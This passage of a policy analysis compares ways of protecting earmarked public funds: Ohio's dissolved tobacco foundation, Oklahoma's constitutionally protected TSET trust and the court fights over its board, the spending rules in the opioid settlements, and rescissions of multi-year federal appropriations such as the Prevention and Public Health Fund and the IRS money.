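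Gallagher said that a proper trust would not have violated the two-year limit, but Harsha thought that money from the treasury could never go into an irrevocable public trust. The Ohio Court of Appeals had been stricter than either of them, holding that only a constitutional amendment could have stopped the legislature. Of these protections, only an amendment would have satisfied all the judges.

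### What Ohio did with the money

The legislature had taken the money to create jobs, but the purpose changed during the long fight over it. The eventual uses included Medicaid for children in families earning between two and three times the federal poverty level, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Ohio Supreme Court OKs shifting Tobacco Fund money* (2010). Nonprofit Quarterly's *Ohio court rules tobacco settlement funds fair game* reported that the governor welcomed the ruling because it would help ensure that all children in Ohio had health coverage.

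There is a serious defence of the sweep, since a legislature choosing in a recession between anti-smoking programmes and health insurance for children could reasonably choose insurance. Groups representing dentists, community health centres and children's services supported the state in court, as did the sitting leaders of both legislative chambers. Heart, lung and cancer charities supported the plaintiffs, along with a former attorney general and a former Senate president. The Ohio Supreme Court declined to say which use was better, because judges decide only whether the legislature has the power to choose.

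Emptying the endowment greatly weakened tobacco prevention in Ohio. *Ohio Smokers Lose Big as Two-Year Legal Battle Comes to an End*, a PR Newswire release from the losing side, cited a November 2010 ranking that put Ohio last among the states for spending on tobacco control. The state had set aside no new money for it that year. The release also credited the foundation with much of the fall in Ohio's adult smoking rate to 20.3 percent. The national rate was 20.6 percent, so Ohio's figure alone is weak evidence of what the foundation had achieved.

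### How Oklahoma's trust works

Oklahoma's leaders saw the risk of diversion before the tobacco settlement money arrived. According to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund v. Stitt*, the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders agreed that they wanted to protect the money from later legislatures. In 2000, they put State Question 692 to the voters. It added section 40 to Article X of the state constitution and created the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust (TSET).

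Drew Edmondson, the attorney general at the time, has said that Oklahoma is the only state to protect its settlement money in this way. The Ohio Supreme Court listed Florida, Idaho, Louisiana and Montana as other states with constitutional limits on such money.

The trust receives 75 percent of Oklahoma's settlement payments each year. The other 25 percent goes to the state government, including a share for the attorney general to enforce the settlement. NonDoc's *State Question 814* (2020) puts the fiscal 2019 total at $69.8 million, so the trust's share was about $52 million. The trust adds this money to its capital and may spend only what the capital earns.

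Because the trust can spend only its earnings, the fund has kept growing, from $1.3 billion in late 2020 to $1.86 billion in June 2024. The trust's budget for fiscal 2024 was $77.7 million, about 4 percent of the fund. The drawback of the earnings-only rule is that most of the money Oklahoma has received for past illness remains invested. But the rule also means that a bad decision by the board can waste only the earnings.

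A board of seven directors chooses how to spend the earnings, while a separate board looks after the investments. Each director has a different appointing official:

- the governor
- the leader of the Senate
- the speaker of the House
- the attorney general
- the state treasurer
- the state auditor
- the state superintendent of schools

The directors serve seven-year terms, and one term ends each year. No more than four directors may belong to the same party, and every congressional district must have at least one. Directors also need expertise in health care or in programmes for children or older people.

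These rules make the board slow to take over. Unless someone dies or resigns, replacing a majority of four directors requires four different officials and takes at least three years, from when the first of their terms ends to when the fourth does. Several of those officials may have left office by then.

Control of the board matters so much because the permitted purposes are broad. The constitution lets the trust pay for tobacco prevention and research into tobacco-related disease, but also for other health care, education for children and services for older people. A board that wanted to please the legislature could lawfully pay for many things that lawmakers would otherwise have to fund from the budget.

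### What the voters refused

Oklahoma's legislature can propose a constitutional amendment by a simple majority in each chamber, without the governor's signature. This makes it easier for lawmakers to propose an amendment than to pass an ordinary law. The main obstacle is that voters must then approve the amendment in a statewide vote.

A ballot question on the trust failed in 2002. The legislature tried again in 2020 with State Question 814, which would have reversed the split of the annual payments, giving 75 percent to the legislature and 25 percent to the trust. Lawmakers would have had to use their share to get federal matching money for Medicaid. The trust would have kept all its existing capital.

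There was a strong argument for State Question 814, because in June 2020 voters had approved an expansion of Medicaid that the state expected to cost it about $164 million. The measure would have covered about $51 million of that. About a third of the $51 million was money the state government was already receiving, so the trust would have lost roughly $35 million a year at the 2019 level of payments. Governor Kevin Stitt supported the change.

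About 58.8 percent of voters rejected the proposal. NonDoc noted that neither side had spent much on the campaign, although health groups ran advertisements in the last days and the trust paid for social media ads promoting its work. Voters had asked for the Medicaid expansion but refused one way of paying for it, so the legislature had to find the money elsewhere. Finance officials dislike earmarks because they can lead to results like this.

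### The attempt to control the board

In 2025 lawmakers asked the trust for $50 million towards a children's hospital in Oklahoma City, but the trust declined to allocate the money immediately. Lawmakers then set out to change the directors' terms, according to KGOU's *Controversial Oklahoma TSET law unconstitutional, high court rules* (2026).

House Bill 2783 provided that directors would "serve at the pleasure of their appointing authority" for up to seven years. The appointing official could have dismissed a director at any time for any reason, and four officials acting together could have replaced a majority of the board in a day instead of over three years. The earnings-only rule would still have protected the capital, so the bill would have affected only the use of roughly $80 million a year.

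The House passed the bill 60 to 30, according to KJRH's *TSET law unconstitutional, OK Supreme Court rules* (2026), and it became law in May without the governor's signature. The trust sued on 1 July 2025. On 6 August the Oklahoma Supreme Court blocked the law, about three weeks before it would have taken effect, and on 13 January 2026 the court struck it down 8 to 1.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court based its decision on one phrase in the constitution, under which directors "shall serve seven-year terms of office". It read "term" to mean a fixed period, relying on a 1913 case about a city lawyer whom the commissioners had appointed for two years but could dismiss whenever they liked. The judges in that case had decided that someone employed on those conditions had no term.

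The state's officials offered several arguments for the law, and the court rejected each of them:

- A replacement would serve out the rest of the dismissed director's seven years, so the term would survive. The court answered that an official who can dismiss a director at will has destroyed the fixed term, whoever serves afterwards.
- An older law already suspends any state officer convicted of a felony, so the directors' terms were never fully fixed. The court found no conflict between a fixed term and removal for a good reason.
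- The constitution does not mention removing TSET directors, so the legislature may fill the gap. The court noted that the constitution does provide for removal from several other boards, which suggested that the omission was deliberate.
- Section 40 lets the legislature pass laws to "further implement" it. The court held that a law cannot implement a provision by contradicting it, and that nobody had shown how fixed terms had prevented the trust from doing its work.

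The officials also argued that the legislature may do anything the constitution does not forbid. Ohio's legislature had won with that principle in 2010. The Oklahoma judges did not reject the principle, but the new law contradicted a provision of Oklahoma's constitution, and Ohio's constitution had no such provision.

Justice Travis Jett dissented but did not defend the law. He thought a district court should have heard the case first, with a temporary order protecting the directors in the meantime. He also doubted that the trust had standing to sue, because section 40 gives it no right to have particular people on its board. Nobody had yet dismissed a director, and the trust had produced no evidence that new directors would break the rules. The majority replied that such a ruling is meant to settle a law's validity before the law does any damage.

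The Oklahoma trust's ability to sue gave it a large advantage over Ohio's foundation. Ohio's legislature abolished the foundation within five weeks of announcing the plan, which it could do because the foundation existed only by statute. The Oklahoma trust exists under the constitution, so it was still there to bring a case. It also had its own lawyers, so it could sue even though the state's attorney general was on the other side. Ohio's board had depended on its attorney general, who opposed it in court.

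### The proposals of 2026

After the ruling, Senate leader Lonnie Paxton told KGOU that it "does not end the conversation". Lawmakers turned back to amending the constitution.

Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma Restructure Administration and Allocation of Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund Amendment* describes the most sweeping proposal, House Joint Resolution 1076, which would have abolished the board of directors and cut the trust's share of future payments from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. The trust would have reinvested a fifth of its earnings, with the rest going first to college scholarships and then to a state education fund. The House approved the resolution by 69 votes to 25 on 25 March and voted to put it on the ballot on 25 August.

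House Joint Resolution 1077 would have moved $1 billion of capital from the $2.2 billion trust to an account under the legislature's control. The Senate Rules Committee passed it 14 to 4 on 23 April, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmakers unveil plan to tap $1B in voter-restricted fund* (2026). Supporters said they wanted to invest the money and spend the earnings on health and education, but the resolution would have let lawmakers spend the capital too. Supporters planned to hold the public vote on 25 August, alongside a primary runoff, the type of election with the lowest turnout.

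Neither resolution reached the voters, nor did House Joint Resolution 1050, another proposal from the same session. The legislature adjourned on 14 May without approving any change to the trust for a 2026 ballot, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmakers have left the building* (2026). Oklahomans did vote on other amendments that year. In August they defeated a measure on reimbursing local governments for lost property tax, as Pierog (2026) reported in *Oklahoma ballot measure on reimbursing local property tax revenue fails*. Both November questions, on the nomination of judges and property tax, also failed, according to UCentral Media's *Oklahoma's Nov. 3 General Election Results*.

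The idea could easily return. Republicans cast almost all the House votes for Resolution 1076, and they kept their large majorities in both chambers in November, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Election Results*. A future legislature needs only a simple majority in each chamber to call a vote, and it would have to win that vote only once.

### Is the trust accountable, and does it work?

Paxton argued that voters elect legislators to decide how to spend public money, but that unelected people control more than $2 billion of it through the trust. He suggested lawmakers could use some of the money to help rural hospitals pay off debt. Julie Daniels, the Senate's majority floor leader, said lawmakers had asked the trust to work with them and that it had declined.

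The directors' defenders reply that voters chose this arrangement knowing it would limit the legislature, and declined to weaken it in 2020. Elected officials also appoint every director. Senator Mary Boren told Public Radio Tulsa that powerful people resented the trust for telling lawmakers to use the same grant application process as everyone else. Steven Crawford, a doctor who helped write the 2000 ballot question, accepted that the children's hospital was a noble cause but told KJRH that the next request could be for roads or prisons.

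It is harder to judge whether the trust has made Oklahomans healthier. Its supporters cite the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *In Win for Public Health, Oklahoma Supreme Court Upholds Independence* (2026), which reports that the trust's telephone helpline has served more than 600,000 people since 2003 and that adult smoking in Oklahoma fell from 28.7 percent in 2001 to 14.1 percent in 2024.

But smoking fell almost everywhere in those years. According to the American Lung Association, the national rate dropped by 54 percent between 2000 and 2023. Oklahoma's decline was larger in percentage points, at 14.6 against 12.5, because it started from a higher rate. Although the years don't match exactly, these figures suggest that Oklahoma did about as well as the country. That is disappointing for a state with a protected source of money, since most states spent far less on prevention than health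 officials recommend. It doesn't prove that the trust failed, because Oklahoma might have done worse without it. A better test would compare Oklahoma with states that had similar smoking rates in 2000 and spent less on prevention.

The critics have a stronger case on accountability. The constitution has no procedure for removing a director who does the job badly, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court did not decide whether even the law on felony convictions applies to TSET directors. The court suggested that the legislature might be able to allow removal in extreme cases, such as a disability too severe for a director to serve. A removal law limited to serious misconduct or incapacity would address part of the critics' complaint without letting officials dismiss directors for refusing a grant.

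## Opioid settlements: spending rules written into the agreement

Since 2021, companies that made, distributed or sold prescription opioids have agreed to pay American governments to end lawsuits over the addiction crisis. The payments are expected to total about $60 billion over nearly two decades (Pattani, 2026, *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*). Unlike the tobacco settlement, the opioid agreements require governments to spend most of the money on treating and preventing addiction.

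The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) covers about a third of the total. In it, three drug wholesalers (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) promised up to $21 billion in 18 annual payments from 2021 to 2038. About $19 billion of this is for abatement, which means reducing the harm from opioids, and most of the rest pays lawyers. The other national settlements define permitted spending in almost the same words, according to the Michigan Association of Counties' *Opioid Settlement Requirements Spending Reporting* (2025).

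### What the money may buy

The full terms appear in Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), which applied the wholesalers' agreement to Michigan. Governments must spend at least 85 percent of the money on "opioid remediation", which covers treatment, prevention and other ways of reducing the harm. At least 70 percent of each state's share must go to future remediation.

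The two minimums differ because remediation includes reimbursement for past programmes. A county can use some of its settlement money to repay itself for treatment it bought in 2017, then spend the repayment on anything. Only the 70 percent must pay for future treatment or prevention.

The 85 percent rule leaves roughly $3 billion for other purposes. Lawyers' fees take more than half of that, and governments may spend the rest on purposes unrelated to opioids. The agreement calls such spending "disfavored by the Parties" but allows it. The 85 percent rule also applies over the full 18 years, not in each year, so a state that spends too much on other things now can promise to make up the difference by 2038.

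An exhibit to the agreement, the *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022), runs to 15 pages. It gives priority to a set of core strategies, which include:

- naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses
- medication for people addicted to opioids
- treatment in jails
- care for pregnant women and for babies born dependent on opioids
- syringe programmes

A longer schedule adds housing, job training, research, support for first responders and the cost of administering the money. The list is "non-exhaustive", so a government can argue that an unlisted use still qualifies.

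### Paying states to end lawsuits

The agreement's incentive payments reward states for ending lawsuits, regardless of how the states spend their money. Thousands of cities and counties could have sued separately. The wholesalers wanted the settlement to stop those suits, so they tied as much as 45 percent of the abatement money to stopping them.

For example, a state that could receive at most $1 billion for abatement gets $550 million as a base payment. It gets another $400 million if it resolves its local governments' claims, either by persuading them to join the settlement or by passing a law that bars their lawsuits, as Michigan did in 2022. If only some of them join, the state can still earn part of the $400 million. The last $50 million depends on no later lawsuit getting past its early stages.

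These payments gave local governments some bargaining power, because a state that needed their signatures had a reason to offer them a good share. That may help explain why local governments control nearly half of the money nationally.

### Who must report, and who can enforce

A government has to report only what it spends on things other than remediation. The report goes to the wholesalers and to the administrator who distributes the payments, and the parties intended the public to see it. The administrator also tracks remediation payments, to the extent that the wholesalers and a committee of state and local representatives agree.

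A county has to report only the spending it admits was not remediation, so it can avoid reporting a doubtful purchase by classifying it as remediation. Some governments did admit to other uses. Filter's *Database Shows How States Have (or Haven't) Used Opioid Settlement Cash* notes that scores of payments in 2022 and 2023 went to purposes that do not qualify as remediation.

Only the states and the companies can enforce the agreement as a whole. Cities and counties have narrower rights, mostly over their own payments and the state's use of the shared abatement money. Patients, bereaved families and charities have no right to sue under it, much like the two former smokers who tried to save Ohio's tobacco endowment.

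The companies have little reason to police the spending. If they think a state has fallen below 85 percent, they must first meet with the committee. After that, they can seek to cut their payments by at most 5 percent of the shortfall, and they cannot reduce money reserved for future remediation. A state that fell $100 million short would lose no more than $5 million.

States and local governments can also sue each other in state court over whether a purchase qualifies. This is a more serious check, but an attorney general who uses it has to sue officials in the same state.

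### How states divided the money

By default, the wholesalers' agreement gives 15 percent of each state's money to the state government and 15 percent to its cities and counties. The other 70 percent goes into an abatement account for future remediation. The state must allocate at least half of that account by region and appoint an advisory committee with at least as many local members as state members. The state must consider the committee's recommendations but does not have to follow them.

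States can replace this arrangement by agreement with their local governments or by law, as long as they keep the 70 percent minimum. Many have done so, dividing the money in very different ways. Local governments directly control about 46 percent of the money in New York and are due about 37 percent in New Mexico. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) reported that Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20 percent.

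The added spending rules also vary. Iowa's agreement with its local governments, set out in the State of Iowa's *Iowa Opioid Allocation* (2022), simply adopts the national list. Many states, including New York, leave part of the money unrestricted. Washington, D.C. went further than the national agreement by banning supplanting.

### Spent, unspent and untraceable

The most complete figures come from a database that KFF Health News compiles with the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and the addiction charity Shatterproof. The team searches government websites, files public records requests and categorises each expenditure. Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash* summarises the results for 2022 and 2023. KFF Health News' *How Governments Spent Opioid Settlement Money* covers 2024, and CBS News' *Dubious buys raise alarm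 over local control of opioid cash* (2026) covers 2025.

| Period | Spent or committed | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | About a third of the $6 billion received | Governments had set aside another third, and the team could not trace the rest |
| 2024 | Nearly $2.7 billion | About 9 percent went to prevention and about 2 percent to law enforcement |
| 2025 | About $3.7 billion | About 9 percent went to housing |

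These rows do not show a trend, because the team changed its methods after the first database and warned against comparing the first two. KFF Health News also could not account for about 20 percent of the money in the 2024 edition using public records.

Law enforcement's share is smaller than the news coverage suggests. KFF Health News counted just over $61 million for it in 2024, including money for social workers who go with police to overdose calls, a practice public health experts largely support. In 2025, large sums across the country went to treatment and recovery housing. The purchases criticized that year were often small, such as $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana.

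In some places, unspent money is the larger problem. New Mexico's state auditor found that cities and counties had received about $110 million in the three years to June 2025 and reported spending only $15 million. Of the 45 that had received money, 22 had reported no spending (KANW, *New Mexico local governments lag in spending opioid settlement funds*, 2026). Roosevelt County had spent $18 of its $390,000.

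Some of these delays have good explanations. Roosevelt and four neighbouring counties agreed to build a treatment centre together, but construction costs rose and they could not find anyone to run it. Many local governments told the auditor that their areas lacked qualified addiction services. Santa Fe, which had spent $605, said it was still working on a plan. Waiting for a good programme may do more for patients than spending quickly on a bad one, but people who needed treatment in those three years got nothing from the money.

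Even full spending records may show little about results. Pennsylvania's settlement trust has paid out $83.7 million for 773 county programmes. In *Is Opioid Settlement Money Saving Lives?*, the spending watchdog Open the Books found that the trust records each programme's cost, type and population served, but not whether it worked.

### Arizona's prisons

Arizona expects $1.14 billion from opioid settlements. In 2024 its governor, Katie Hobbs, and the legislature moved $115 million to the state prison system to help close a budget deficit, according to Pain News Network's *New Jersey Town 'Wasted' Opioid Settlement Money on Concerts*. The attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued to reverse the transfer. Her case ended when the judge said she had no evidence that the prisons were using the money improperly.

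Two years later, the state's auditor general reported that the prisons had spent $50.9 million of settlement money in 2024 and lacked records showing that it went to approved purposes. Arizona Capitol Times' *Mayes weighs challenge against allegedly misspent opioid settlement* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Hobbs's office said the money had paid for treating prisoners with hepatitis C, a liver infection that people can catch by sharing needles. The national list allows this only if the infection came from injecting opioids, and Mayes's office said the prisons had no documents to prove the link. Hobbs and Republican lawmakers both proposed taking another $40 million, and Mayes said she was considering a second lawsuit.

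Whether Arizona broke the rule on permitted uses therefore depends on records that the prisons apparently did not keep. Mayes also argued that, because the state was already responsible for treating prisoners with hepatitis C, the real purpose of the transfer was "backfilling the budget deficit". She may well be right, but the national list does not forbid backfilling.

The auditor warned that breaking the rules could cost Arizona more than $1 billion in future payments. That seems unlikely under the wholesalers' agreement, which lets up to 15 percent of the money go to other purposes, including lawyers' fees. If none of the $50.9 million qualified, the improper spending would be about 4.5 percent of Arizona's expected total. The penalty for exceeding the 15 percent limit is also very small. However, Arizona's money comes from several settlements, and its own agreements with local governments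 may be stricter.

### Medicaid in Washington, D.C.

The dispute in Washington, D.C. is more clearly about supplanting. The city's 2027 budget uses about $2.3 million of settlement money for its contribution to Medicaid and at least $5.5 million for addiction treatment centres. The general budget used to pay for both. More than 80 people and 30 organisations signed a letter of protest, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *D.C. budget battle over opioid funds*.

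The national list clearly covers the treatment centres, and may also cover the Medicaid contribution if it pays for addiction treatment. But Chad Jackson, who chairs the city's opioid commission, argued that the plan broke the city's own law against supplanting, and on the facts reported he seems to be right.

*Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a heated meeting about the plan in July 2026, but the city created his commission only to give advice, so it can do little about the plan. The city council could also change the ban, which is an ordinary local law.

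### Police equipment in New York and Louisiana

Counties in New York have spent tens of thousands of dollars of opioid settlement money on surveillance cameras, technology for getting data from locked phones, and goggles that simulate being drunk, according to records obtained by the Legal Action Center, an advocacy group. In Louisiana, sheriffs spent millions on law enforcement gear and police technology.

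The national list includes programmes that steer people into treatment instead of jail, and training for officers in responding to overdoses. It doesn't mention cameras or phone technology. Even so, HealthDay's *Agencies In New York And Beyond Pass The Buck* (2026) describes the New York purchases as "likely legal", because the list is open to interpretation and part of the state's money is unrestricted.

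People who objected could not find an official willing to act. Jasmine Budnella of VOCAL-NY, which tracks the settlement money, said state agencies kept referring complaints to one another. She wanted someone with the power to tell a county it had misspent the money and impose a consequence. Louisiana's decision to give sheriffs a fixed share made purchases like these predictable, since sheriffs know more about policing than about treating addiction.

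### Why supplanting can satisfy the list

A list of approved uses restricts how settlement money is spent, but not how the money it replaces is spent. According to ArcaMax's *Swap funds or add services?*, Scott County, Indiana, spent more than $250,000 of its settlement money on salaries for its health director and emergency medical staff, whom it already employed. The money that usually paid those salaries then helped buy an ambulance and gave the health department a financial cushion.

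The settlement account would show only the salaries, which a county can plausibly defend as remediation, even though the settlement money had also made the ambulance possible.

The agreement's drafters could have closed this gap by requiring new programmes, but two footnotes in the list state that words such as "expand" and "provide" do not indicate "a preference for new or existing programs". Under "expand availability of treatment", a county may therefore pay for a clinic that has been open for ten years and add no patients.

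There is a reasonable argument for using settlement money to replace existing funding. KFF Health News' *Why Opioid Settlement Money Is Paying County Employees' Salaries* reports that officials in poor and rural counties say they are trying to stretch tight budgets. An existing clinic has staff and patients, and losing it could do more harm than a new programme would do good. A strict ban on supplanting could even force a county to close a clinic it could no longer afford while opening a new one with settlement money. Nevada and Connecticut have made a similar case for using the money to support social services that lost federal funding.

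The argument depends on whether the service would otherwise have closed. The settlement money preserved $5.5 million of treatment if Washington, D.C. would have cut that much from its treatment centres, but if the city would have found the money anyway, the settlement added nothing to treatment and only freed $5.5 million for the rest of the budget. The Medicaid payment is harder to defend because the city had paid that recurring cost from general revenue for years.

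Robert Kent, a former lawyer at the White House drug policy office, thinks replacing existing funding with settlement money will not ease the opioid crisis. That is true where the existing funding was not at risk of being cut. A fairer rule would let a government replace its own spending only after showing that its revenue had fallen and that it had cut other services by at least as much.

### Compared with the tobacco money

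The opioid rules have probably done better at keeping money on its stated purpose than the tobacco settlement, which had no spending rules. Under the wholesalers' agreement, a state that openly put 30 percent of its money into its general budget, as the states together did with their early tobacco money, would be in breach. Mayes and Jackson could also cite the rules when they objected, an option critics of the tobacco diversions did not have.

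It is much less clear that the opioid rules have produced more new spending. Tobacco prevention was a new expense for most states, but governments were already paying for addiction treatment when the opioid money arrived, so they had far more existing spending to replace. The KFF database records what each payment bought but, like the GAO's tobacco surveys, cannot show whether governments would have paid for it without the settlement.

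Overdose deaths are not enough to settle the question either. Deaths involving opioids fell in 2023 and 2024, but governments had spent or committed only about a third of their early payments by the end of 2023, and many other things affect the death rate.

The hardest test of the spending rules may come in a future recession. States used the most tobacco settlement money to cover deficits in the years after the 2001 recession, and the wholesalers' opioid settlement payments run until 2038.

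## US federal money granted years ahead and then cut

Congress can grant money for many years at once. Ohio's constitution limits appropriations to two years, but the US Constitution applies that limit only to the army. A long grant lets a programme's managers plan ahead, and the programme's opponents have to pass a new law to stop the money.

Opponents of federal programs have often managed to cut money granted years ahead. In 2010 Congress gave a new public health fund a permanent appropriation, but the fund has since lost about 40 percent of the money scheduled for 2013 to 2029. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, about $80 billion to spend by 2031, and the IRS has since lost two-thirds of it. Since the 1970s Congress had approved public broadcasting's money two years early to make political retaliation harder, but public broadcasting lost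 everything Congress had approved for its next two years.

### Granted, committed and paid

Federal money is easiest to take back before an agency commits it by signing a contract or awarding a grant, because a rescission normally cancels only spending authority that the agency has not yet committed.

Suppose an agency receives $100 million for five years. After two years it has paid out $20 million and signed contracts for another $30 million. Congress can cancel the remaining $50 million without breaking an agreement. Signing contracts faster would leave less for Congress to cancel, but it would also make the agency more likely to waste money.

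The later years of a permanent appropriation are even more vulnerable to cuts. The law already grants the money, but the agency can't commit it until the fiscal year it is meant for begins. Federal fiscal years start on 1 October and are named for the calendar year in which they end.

### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, created the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010. Public health advocates had wanted a guaranteed source of money outside the annual budget process. A Senate committee proposed $80 billion over ten years, but the final act provided $15 billion. The annual amount was to rise from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion in 2015 and stay there permanently.

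Congress has changed the schedule five times. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). Each of the first five columns of amounts covers a single year, and the last gives the total loss for all the years in the row.

| Fiscal year | 2010 act ($m) | After 2012 law | After 2016 law | After 2017 law | Current law | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
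| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2015–17 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 900 | 800 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 2020–21 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 800 | 950 | 2,100 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
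| 2024 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,525 | 950 |
| 2028–29 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,725 | 550 |

The cuts total $12.95 billion out of an original $32.75 billion. The Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012 cut $6.25 billion, nearly half of the amount lost. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 cut $3.5 billion, a stopgap spending law in 2017 cut $750 million, and laws of 2018 and 2022 together cut a net $2.45 billion.

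The fund received its original amount only in 2010, 2011 and 2012. It was first due to reach $2 billion in 2015, but that date has moved to 2022, then to 2025, and now to 2030. The automatic cuts in the 2011 budget law, which Doran uses as his example of soft entrenchment, took another $671 million from the fund between 2013 and 2023.

### How an offset works

Congress made most of these cuts to pay for something else. Its rules discourage bills that add to the deficit, so the sponsors of a costly bill look for savings to include in it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates a bill's cost against a projection of federal spending over the next ten years under current law. That projection includes permanent appropriations in every year, so a bill that lowers one produces a saving on paper, which the sponsors can use to offset their new costs.

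An annual appropriation is much less useful for this purpose, because Congress has not yet enacted next year's. The permanent appropriation was meant to protect the fund, but it also gave lawmakers a large sum of future spending to cut.

How much the sponsors of a cut save depends on when the government would have paid out the money. In 2017 the House passed a health bill that would have abolished the fund. The CBO estimated that this would cancel $12.0 billion of spending authority over ten years but save only $8.8 billion in payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund*. The amounts differ because agencies pay out grants over several years. The difference between spending authority and payments may also explain why *Promoting Prevention Through the Affordable Care Act* puts the 2012 cut at $5 billion, although the original and revised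 funding schedules differ by $6.25 billion.

The 2012 law extended a payroll tax cut and postponed a reduction in what Medicare pays doctors. The Cures Act paid for medical research and for grants to fight opioid addiction. It also set up separate accounts for its new spending, so a later cut to the Prevention Fund could not affect those accounts. These were all reasonable uses of the money, but in 2012 a programme to prevent illness in 2021 had few defenders compared with doctors who faced a pay cut the next month.

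Lawmakers also find distant cuts less painful, because nobody has yet received a grant or hired staff with the money. In the 2018 law, for example, Congress restored $400 million for 2019 to 2021, the three nearest years, but took more than $1.5 billion from later years. *The Institute of Medicine's New Report on Living Well With Chronic Illness* had already described the fund as "vulnerable to attempts to balance the federal budget".

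The permanent appropriation gave the fund some protection from repeal. In the 2015–16 Congress, both chambers passed a bill to abolish it, but Obama vetoed the bill and the House could not override him. A 2017 bill to abolish the fund died in the Senate. If the fund had needed an annual appropriation, its opponents would only have had to stop one chamber from renewing it. The Trump administration has proposed abolishing the fund in 2027.

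### Did the fund increase public health spending?

The 2010 act called for "expanded and sustained national investment" in prevention and let the health secretary choose the programmes unless Congress did so. In 2013 the secretary used $454 million, almost half of the fund's money for that year, to help people enrol in the act's new health insurance. The department argued that insured people get more preventive care. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected.

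Since 2014 Congress has decided each year where the fund's money goes, and it has preferred programmes that already existed. It dropped Community Transformation Grants, a new scheme that had paid for measures such as safer pavements and access to healthy food. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has received more than 80 percent of the fund's money. By 2023 the fund supplied 61 percent of the CDC's immunisation budget and 51 percent of its tobacco prevention budget.

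The Congressional Research Service therefore used the CDC to test whether the fund had increased spending. It added up the agency's money for its main public health programmes, left out emergency funding such as the Covid-19 grants, and adjusted for inflation. In 2023 dollars, the total rose from $9.45 billion in 2009 to $9.62 billion in 2010, when the fund began. The total did not exceed the 2010 level in any year up to 2023, although the fund supplied 7 to 13 percent of the money from 2011 onwards.

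The result suggests supplanting but doesn't prove it. The 2011 budget law also capped ordinary appropriations, so the CDC's budget might have shrunk without the fund. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Spurious Rationale for Killing the Public Health Fund* argued that these caps would make the fund's money very hard to replace if Congress abolished the fund. If so, the fund may have given the CDC a good deal more than it would otherwise have had.

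The 2026 budget is better evidence of supplanting because the fund's money rose sharply in a single year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), the CDC received $212 million more from the fund than in 2025, but Congress cut the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million in the same law. The agency's total for public health programmes fell slightly. The fund's contribution to chronic disease prevention rose by $208 million, while the total budget for that work fell by $1 million.

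The extra money did not raise total funding above the previous year's level. The amounts for chronic disease prevention match so closely that lawmakers almost certainly used one source to replace the other. They might have cut the CDC even without the extra money, since the administration wants much lower spending and has asked for an 18 percent cut to comparable programmes in 2027.

The 2010 act included a limited safeguard, which requires the secretary to use the money to raise spending above its 2008 level. Because that baseline is a fixed sum, inflation makes it easier to exceed every year, and an agency can meet the requirement even as its budget falls in real terms.

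### The IRS loses two-thirds of its grant

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS $79.4 billion on top of its annual budget, mostly to catch people who underpay their taxes. The IRS was to have until 30 September 2031 to use the money. *Snapshot* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), lists four rescissions of this money.

| Law | Cut ($ billion) | Left from the original grant ($ billion) |
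|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 | 1.4 | 78.0 |
| Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 | 20.2 | 57.8 |
| Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025 | 20.2 | 37.6 |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 | 11.7 | 26.0 |

The cuts total about $53.5 billion, leaving about $26 billion. Fox Rothschild's *Partial Government Shutdown Ends With Funding Deal That Will Slash IRS Budget* (2026) says only $10 billion remains, but that is roughly the amount not yet spent. The IRS had spent $16.5 billion by the end of March 2026.

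Congress cut $41.8 billion, or 92 percent, of the $45.6 billion for enforcement. It did not cut the money for taxpayer services, such as answering the phone. It took the latest $11.7 billion from operations support, which pays for buildings and computer systems.

The first cut was part of a deal between President Biden and House Republicans to raise the federal borrowing limit. The second came from the same deal, according to ITEP, a research group that wants stronger tax enforcement. Lawmakers moved the money from the second cut to other domestic programmes, so that cut worked much like an offset.

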